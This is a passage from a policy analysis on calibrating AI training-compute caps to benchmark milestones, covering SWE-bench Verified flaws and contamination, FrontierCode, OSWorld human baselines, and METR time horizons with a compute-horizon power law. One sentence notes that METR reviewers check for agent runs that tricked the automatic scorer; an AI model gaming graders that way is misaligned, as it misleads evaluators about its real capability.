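Whether the cap is based on the first model to pass or the one trained with the least compute makes a much bigger difference. In the summer of 2025, three open-weight models small enough to run on a single well-equipped computer passed 50 percent within a month of one another. They are among the smallest known to have done so. The developers reported these scores themselves, and gpt-oss-20b's score is for its highest reasoning setting.

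| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active parameters | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 1.1 | Mistral | 24 billion | 24 billion | July 2025 | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | July 2025 | 51.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | August 2025 | 60.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 | Mistral | 24 billion | 24 billion | December 2025 | 68.0% |

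OpenAI said that training gpt-oss-20b took just over a tenth of the chip time needed for gpt-oss-120b. That implies gpt-oss-20b used roughly 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a lower score on SWE-bench Verified less than a year earlier.

Some of this progress may come from training on one kind of task. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects alongside the benchmark, and developers have since built many more. Mistral trained Devstral specifically to resolve GitHub issues. Such a model may still be weak at other long tasks, and if so, using its training compute would set the calibration point too low. SWE-bench Verified can't test for this weakness because all its tasks are repairs to Python projects.

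### Public, cheap and comparable

The benchmark has several advantages for setting a cap. Anyone can download the tasks and try to repeat a developer's result. Grading is automatic, and a lucky success on one task raises the score by only 0.2 percentage points. Developers also reported scores for most of the leading models of 2024 and 2025, the period that matters here. The SWE-bench website has a ranking in which every model uses the same simple scaffold, so their scores can be compared directly.

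Developers' own scores are less uniform. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch uses 484, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 tasks OpenAI left out, its score would have been 71.5 percent instead of 74.9. The real effect is probably far smaller, because when Epoch checked one model's results with and without its own 16 exclusions, the score changed by a tenth of a point.

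Epoch now labels the benchmark "flawed", however, and the reasons go well beyond missing tasks.

### OpenAI's audit

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

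The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the audited tasks. In 35.5 percent, the hidden tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint look for a function named get_annotation, so a good patch fails unless the model happens to choose that name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue left out. One SymPy task, for instance, describes one fault, but its tests cover three.

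These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for a strong model. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16 percent. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed, so the audit roughly doubled that estimate but did not show that most of the benchmark was flawed.

A pass mark of 50 percent is still fairly reliable despite flaws of this kind. About 418 sound tasks remain, a model needs only 250, and unfair tests make its score too low if anything. Very high scores are less reliable. A model that solved all of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, but the product blog CodingFleet reports a Claude record of 93.9 percent. A model with that score must have passed more than 50 of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

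A model can pass an impossible task if it saw the answer in its training data, which is known as contamination. This can easily happen because the projects are open source and their later versions contain the fixes. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, from Django, it recalled a setting that was not requested in the issue but was introduced in a later version of Django.

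Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than enough to lift a model over a pass mark of 80 percent. OpenAI didn't run the same check on the models of 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect at the 50 percent mark is unknown. If it were equally large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still pass with 56 percent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenHands would drop to about 47. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing results on issues from before and after the start of that year. They saw little difference for most models, but the models solved too few tasks for the comparison to reveal much.

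OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of similar design, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the Pro tasks are broken too. The best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so Pro was also running out of room to measure further improvement.

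### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a fair test checks only what the code does. METR (2026) examined whether the projects' maintainers would accept patches that the automatic grader had passed. Four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool), reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

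The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. To check the maintainers' consistency, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68 percent.

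Even with that correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than benchmark scores. METR also found that merge rates were rising nearly ten percentage points a year more slowly than scores, but it considers this result shaky because it depends on which models are in the sample.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches matter to a cap. A patch that works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions still shows that the model found and fixed the fault by itself, but one that passes the tests without solving the problem shows only that the tests were too weak. The maintainers found both kinds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the table above gives as the first model to pass both 50 and 60 percent, passed far more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed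 at their basic purpose. The improvement from there to Claude Opus 4 came mostly from tasks on which the newer model passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. So for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that sets the calibration point, some of the gap reflects a failure to solve the problem.

METR does not regard its result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can, and better instructions might well fix many style problems. The review was also lenient in one respect, since METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they usually rely on.

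Before the correction, merge rates were between a third and half of the automatic grader's scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, with passing patches for 63 of the 95 tasks, so the maintainers would have merged at most about a third of its attempts. If the milestone required maintainers to merge half of a model's patches, probably none of the five models would have met it.

### A stricter bar: FrontierCode

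Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of them scores zero because a maintainer would refuse it. A patch that passes every blocker gets a weighted score on the full list of criteria, which includes things like readability.

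Software checks many of the criteria by running hidden tests, measuring how much code the patch changes, and running the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. A language model grades style and design.

One task is to write a single function through which a C++ program will print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of multi-line warnings, sending the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if a programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new destination. This flaw counts as a blocker under the task's criteria.

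Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. It puts more emphasis on requirements that an agent has to work out for itself, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 42.8. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1 percent, for Fable 5.2.

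With a pass mark of 50 percent, this bar would move the milestone from the winter of 2024–25 to November 2026 at the earliest. Fable 5.2 narrowly misses that mark, so no model would have reached the milestone by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 would qualify if the mark were lowered to 45 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, which was available by early September, would qualify at 40 percent.

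The score differs from a merge rate because a patch that clears every blocker can still earn less than full points. A blocked patch always earns zero, so the share of patches that clear the blockers must be at least as high as the score. Fable 5.2 therefore cleared them in at least 49.1 percent of its attempts, and may well have done so in more than half. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers the previous version, notes that Cognition reports the pass rate separately. The pass rate would be a better milestone than the score because it corresponds more directly to a maintainer's decision to accept or reject a patch.

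The version of the benchmark matters as much as the pass mark. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 original tasks and 34.3 percent on the hardest 100. By September, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), three models had reached 50 percent on the hardest 100 in version 1.1: GPT-6 Astra (53.3), Claude Fable 5.1 (50.9) and Cognition's own SWE-2 (50.0). On version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra lost about ten points and SWE-2 fell to 23.9. A regulator using version 1.1 would have counted both models as competent agents, but waiting seven weeks for version 2.0 would have led the regulator to put them in different classes.

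FrontierCode is also harder to write into law. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't reproduce the results as they can with SWE-bench Verified. The company also competes with the developers whose models it ranks.

The stricter bar would mainly loosen the cap. Nesov's rough guess for the training compute of the first Fable 5 model is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No low-compute model comes close to passing the stricter bar. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 19.3 and 17.7 percent on FrontierCode 2.0. But small open-weight models overtook the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified within nine months, so they may eventually pass this bar too.

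A cap at the level of Fable 5.2 would permit nearly every agent in use before the autumn of 2026. That might suit a government that wants to stop only agents good enough to replace a careful engineer. Tool-only advocates want to stop agents that can finish a job unaided, even untidily. For them, 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified is the better of the two marks, though its weakness is that the jobs are so short.

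## Computer use: matching people on OSWorld

OSWorld, a benchmark led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, tests ordinary desktop work, such as using spreadsheets and email, which SWE-bench Verified does not cover. Its natural pass mark is the score of the people who tried the same tasks. A single model first passed that mark in February 2026, a year after a model first reached the software-repair milestone of solving half of SWE-bench Verified.

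### How the test works

The original benchmark, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), sets 369 tasks on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu Linux. The tasks use common free programs, such as Chrome, the Thunderbird email program, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice office suite. In 101 tasks, the agent has to use several programs. In a typical task, an image is open in GIMP and the agent has to fill the background with green. In one of the longest, the agent marks students' multiple-choice exams and enters the results in a spreadsheet.

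At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and replies with a short piece of code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. The machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This continues until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then checks the final state of the machine, and the agent gets credit for the right result however it got there. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script looks for them in the browser's files.

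Xie and colleagues also gave the tasks to computer science students who had not used the programs before. The students completed 72.36 percent of them, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24 percent, working from a text description of the screen. No model that relied on screenshots alone exceeded 5.8 percent. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because thirty of the tasks are impossible and the correct response is to say so. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would score 8 percent.

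### From 12 percent to the students' level

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported in October that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9 percent on OSWorld, or 22.0 percent with more steps. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported a new record of 38.1 percent in January for a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning on screens, menus and text fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4 percent in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 66.3 percent in November.

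A scaffold combining two models passed the human baseline before any single model did. In December 2025, the company Simular scored 72.6 percent with Agent S3, which used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, made ten attempts at each task and selected the best. Agent S3 scored 66.0 percent with Opus 4.5 alone and one attempt at each task. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over five runs with one attempt at each task. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 75.0 percent.

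Opus 4.6 beat the students by about one task. As with SWE-bench Verified, the margin of error is more than four points either way, so neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead of the students, but later models were. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark team's own results up to August, lists top scores of 86.0 percent for a single model, Claude Fable 5, and 90.2 percent for a system from the company Intelligence Indeed.

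When models crossed the human baseline also depends on how testers run them. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task, but the usual limit is now 100. In the benchmark team's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent with 15 steps and 62.9 percent with 100, so part of the rise since 2024 comes from giving agents more steps. OpenAI first reported 64.7 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, well below the baseline. Just by no longer shrinking the screenshots, it raised the same model's score to 74.0 percent, above the baseline.

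Scaffolds can make an even larger difference. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0 percent by itself and 56.0 percent inside an earlier version of Simular's scaffold. By late February 2026, a scaffold from Lenovo had brought Opus 4.5 to 74.5 percent with a single attempt at each task. If results with any scaffold count, Opus 4.5 is therefore the earliest released model to have met the mark, and the milestone moves back to its release in November 2025. The calibration point hardly changes, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same rough compute estimate, about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

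### A small open-weight model above the baseline

Of the models known to pass, Holo3-35B-A3B probably took the least compute to train. The French company H Company released this open-weight model on 31 March 2026. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. H Company reports a score of 77.8 percent in *Holo3-35B-A3B*, and the benchmark team measured 80.4 percent over two runs. Moonshot's much larger open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1 percent.

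H Company built Holo3 by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a mixture of public data, human examples and synthetic records of agents at work. If Alibaba used as much text for that base model as it did for Qwen3, pretraining took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the estimate for Opus 4.6. The total for Holo3 must be higher because it includes H Company's own training, and a rule that counts teacher models could add much more. Models smaller than Holo3 have not come close in the verified results. The best with fewer than 10 billion parameters, AutoGLM-OS-9B, scored 48.0 percent.

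### Why desktop work suits a tool-only rule

Tool-only advocates worry about agents that can act across many kinds of work. OSWorld covers more of that range than a set of Python repairs, and the skill it tests carries over to programs outside the benchmark. Many organisations rely on old or specialised software that other programs can't control directly. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* explains that companies used to need a custom connector for each such system, but a model that can read a screen and use a mouse doesn't need one. Such a model could work wherever an office employee can.

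The benchmark also tests action without supervision. OpenAI's instructions to its agent included "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." In Operator, the product built on the same model, OpenAI made the agent ask the user before completing an action with outside effects, such as sending an email, and refuse banking transactions. Operator was closer to a supervised tool, but because the supervision came from the product's design and not from a limit on what the model could do, the unsupervised score is the relevant one for a compute cap.

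Most OSWorld tasks are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12 percent of tasks take more than 20. Matching people on OSWorld therefore shows that a model can do many kinds of small job, but not whether it can combine them into an afternoon's work.

The benchmark team released a harder successor in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 5 leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, with 44.3 percent of tasks fully completed. It met an average of 77.7 percent of the checkpoints in each task, so it often did most of a task without finishing it. The same model scored 83.4 percent on the older benchmark.

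### Terminals, repairs and an old baseline

Epoch AI's review of the benchmark found that much of it requires little clicking. About 15 percent of the tasks need only a terminal, where a user types commands. In another 30 percent, an agent can replace most of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, a model can fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with a few lines of code instead of by hand, as a person would. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 download spreadsheet-editing software to do this, even though its scaffold had no tool for running code.

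This makes OSWorld a less independent check on coding benchmarks than it appears, but the shortcut alone can't explain a human-level score. An agent that solved all of those tasks would score 45 percent, and to match the students it would still need to solve half of the remaining tasks, which require using the screen. The shortcut may not matter much for a cap anyway, because an agent that completes office work through a terminal has still completed it.

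Faulty tasks are a more serious problem. Epoch AI judged about 10 percent of the tasks invalid because of serious errors, including wrong answer keys and scripts that check for things the instructions never mention. One task asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but its script also requires pickup and return at noon. Many other tasks are ambiguous. One of Epoch's two reviewers couldn't tell whether an instruction to align a textbox meant moving the box or the words inside it, while the other thought it more clearly meant the words. A model able to use the program can still fail such a task by choosing the wrong interpretation.

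The tasks also change. About a tenth depend on live websites, which can alter their pages or start blocking automated visitors. In July 2025, the benchmark team, XLANG Lab, released a corrected version after working through about 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes one task that needed a download button the website had since removed, and others that accepted only one of several valid solutions. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checking scripts to keep scores comparable, but Epoch AI found that the release also changed most of the instructions and that XLANG Lab later revised another 10 percent of them.

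Scores from before and after July 2025 are therefore only loosely comparable. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 38.1 percent on the original version and at most 31.3 percent when XLANG Lab tested it on the new one, although different step limits may explain some of the drop.

XLANG Lab still uses the students' 2024 result as the human baseline, so it compares people on the faulty tasks with models on the corrected ones. Students tested today would probably do better. If, for example, errors had made a tenth of the original tasks impossible, the students would have solved about 80 percent of the sound ones (72.4 / 0.9). The first single model to reach 80 percent in the verified results is Holo3, in April 2026. Raising the baseline to 80 percent would delay the milestone by only two months, but it would lower the calibration point about a hundredfold, because the first model to pass would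 also be the one that took the least compute to train, a small open-weight model. This result is fragile, since Holo3's own developer measured a score just below 80.

The human baseline also depends on who is tested. The computer science students were comfortable with computers but had never used the programs, and someone who works in LibreOffice every day would presumably beat them. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.6, which scored 72.1 percent in the verified results, still lagged behind the most skilled people. Human scores on WebArena, the older test with working websites, give an idea of the possible variation. Xie and colleagues' students completed 88 percent of a sample of its tasks, while OpenAI quotes a human score of 78.2 percent for the full test. A difference of ten points either way on OSWorld would put the baseline between 62 and 82 percent, a range that includes the scores of both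 Opus 4.5 and Holo3.

### The lag behind coding

The table compares scores on software repair and computer use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's computer-use score is from the original OSWorld, and the others are from OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab measured those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and the developers reported the rest.

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
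| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 49.0% | 14.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 80.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | 72.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model past the software-repair milestone, completed only half as many desktop tasks as the students. The gap does not necessarily close as coding improves. GPT-5.2 nearly equalled Opus 4.5 at software repair but scored 19 points lower at computer use, though larger screenshots might have raised its score, as they did its successor's.

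Part of the twelve-month lag comes from the pass marks, which are 72 percent on OSWorld and 50 percent on the other test. If both were 50 percent, the first general-purpose model to pass OSWorld without an elaborate scaffold would be Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If models with elaborate scaffolds also count, the first is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the lag shrinks to two months.

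A cap based on coding alone, set in February 2025 at the estimated compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25 FLOP), would have stopped larger training runs a year before any single model matched the students at office work. It would have held back better assistants for spreadsheets and email because of a danger that had so far appeared mainly in software. It would also probably have blocked Opus 4.6, whose estimated compute is about twice as high. Waiting for the computer-use milestone would have allowed larger training runs for that extra year, but the resulting cap would have been perhaps twice as high, a difference small enough to be an error in the estimates.

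The same coding cap would have missed Holo3 even with a tenfold safety margin, and so would a cap based on Opus 4.6, because both caps are based on the first model to pass a test. A cap based on gpt-oss-20b, which passed the coding test with the least training compute (3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP), would have barely caught Holo3. A regulator would also have had little warning from coding scores about a model like Holo3, which H Company trained specifically to operate screens. A regulator that revises its cap over time therefore needs to watch both tests, even though they lead to similar compute figures.

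## Task length: the one-hour and one-day time horizons

Most repairs in SWE-bench Verified and most desktop jobs in OSWorld take a person minutes, so a high score on either test doesn't show how long a job an agent can finish. The testing group METR measures this directly by estimating an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when METR expects the agent to succeed at it half the time. A regulator could set the pass mark at one hour or at an eight-hour working day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first models to reach those marks, and they were also the first to pass the software-repair and computer-use milestones.

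### From human times to a horizon

METR's January 2026 suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR converts results on these tasks into a time horizon.

METR first hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and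 used an expert's value instead.

Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success (p) from the human time (t):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

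METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 77 percent chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 14 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The same curve gives the horizon at 80 percent reliability, where the odds of success are four to one. Since ln 4 is 1.39, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than at 50 percent, a factor of about five. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found the same fivefold gap. The gap was slightly larger for GPT-5, for which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

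### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs to do the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. People often misread them as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go. An agent could also run all night and still fail a task that takes a person ten minutes.

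The hours in a time horizon must belong to a single connected task. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

A model with a 50 percent success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found similar consistency across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60 percent if each run had been an independent draw. For a tool-only cap, this makes a 50 percent success rate more serious than it sounds. An agent with a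 one-hour horizon can do some one-hour jobs every time, and a user who learns which ones can delegate them with confidence.

METR doesn't publish horizons for 99 percent reliability. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

### The models that crossed each mark

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50 percent horizons, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

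| Model | Released | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 min–1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min–1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min–2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min–21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h) |
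| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | About 12 h (5.3–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | Not measured | 16 h or more |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet either just reached one hour or just missed it, depending on the task suite. If it missed, the first model to reach one hour was o3, which OpenAI released two months later and probably trained with somewhat more compute. Which model first reached two hours also depends on the suite. On the original suite, xAI's Grok 4 fell ten minutes short in July 2025, and GPT-5 passed two hours the following month. On the new suite, o3 had already passed two hours by one minute in April.

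The change of task suite affected some models' horizons much more than others. GPT-5's horizon rose 55 percent and Opus 4.5's rose 11 percent, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR attributes most of these changes to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The table includes the correction for Opus 4.6, but the January figures for the older models predate it.

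Opus 4.6 was the first model with an estimated horizon above eight hours, but its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its true horizon may be below eight. The interval is so wide because the model could do most of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans need for the very long ones are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

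METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper found a doubling time of seven months since 2019. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the working-week figure is much less certain than the one-hour figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

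### How much the readings can bear

Even the one-hour reading depends heavily on the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. But it completed none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the fitted horizon to 59 minutes, the figure METR first published. There were so few tasks of either length that replacing a handful could have changed the estimate.

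The human times add another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis treating those times as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon could then be anywhere from 26 minutes to 2.3 hours, and Opus 4.6's from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time barely changed, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't alter the trend. Such an error would still affect a milestone, which depends on the level of the horizon.

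This matters more for the one-day mark than for the one-hour mark, because METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and estimated the rest. For recent models, using a reasonable alternative to the shape of METR's curve lowers the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent, enough to bring Opus 4.6 down to just under eight hours.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether a given increase in horizon always represents the same amount of progress. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A milestone at 10 or 15 minutes would be a poor choice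 because models with nearly equal ability could fall on opposite sides of it. One hour and eight hours are both above that range.

### Converting a horizon into compute

A regulator could read the calibration point directly from the model that passed, as with the other milestones. Time horizons also allow a different approach, which is to estimate how much more compute a longer horizon requires. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express the 50 percent horizon (Y) as a function of effective compute, which is training compute (C) times a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms (A). They conclude that the relationship is a power law:

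Y = k × (A × C)^γ

Here k is a constant and γ is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1 percent.

The paper's theoretical argument starts from the steady exponential growth of both time horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute limits how many experiments developers can run. Algorithms would then have improved at a steady rate too. If steady growth in effective compute produced steady growth in horizons throughout, the elasticity of horizons with respect to effective compute must have been constant, which means the two are related by a power law.

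The paper tests this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same algorithms for models of different sizes, so A is fixed and only C varies. A power law should appear as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the 30 data points, which cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, come close to one. If each combination of family and benchmark has its own starting level, a single slope explains 91 percent of the remaining variation.

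The fit improves to 95 percent after an adjustment for each model's balance of parameters and training text. Meta trained all the Llama models on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error at the best balance. The slope of the adjusted line is the elasticity, about 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by 37 percent (2^0.454 = 1.37).

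To find the compute needed for a longer horizon, take two models with the same algorithms and divide one equation by the other. The terms k and A cancel, which leaves

Y₂ / Y₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^0.454

and therefore

C₂ / C₁ = (Y₂ / Y₁)^(1/0.454) ≈ (Y₂ / Y₁)^2.2.

With algorithms fixed, an eight-hour horizon takes 8^2.2, or about 97, times as much compute as a one-hour horizon. A cap calibrated to one day would be higher than one calibrated to one hour by the same factor.

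The required reliability makes almost as much difference. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time can complete 12-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, given the usual fivefold gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. To complete one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, it needs a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, which takes 5^2.2, or about 35, times as much compute. A legal standard of "one hour" must therefore specify a success rate. On METR's scale, one hour at 80 percent is roughly the level of Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

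The formula also implies that adding a safety margin to the cap shortens the horizon relatively little. Cutting compute tenfold divides the horizon by only 10^0.454, or 2.8. With the same algorithms, a cap set at a tenth of the training compute of a model with a one-hour horizon would still allow agents with a 21-minute horizon.

### When algorithms improve

Algorithms also improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate their progress by working out how fast horizons would have grown from additional compute alone and attributing the rest of the growth to algorithms. They find that algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.5 every year, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9 to 37. Their estimate includes post-training, which many others leave out.

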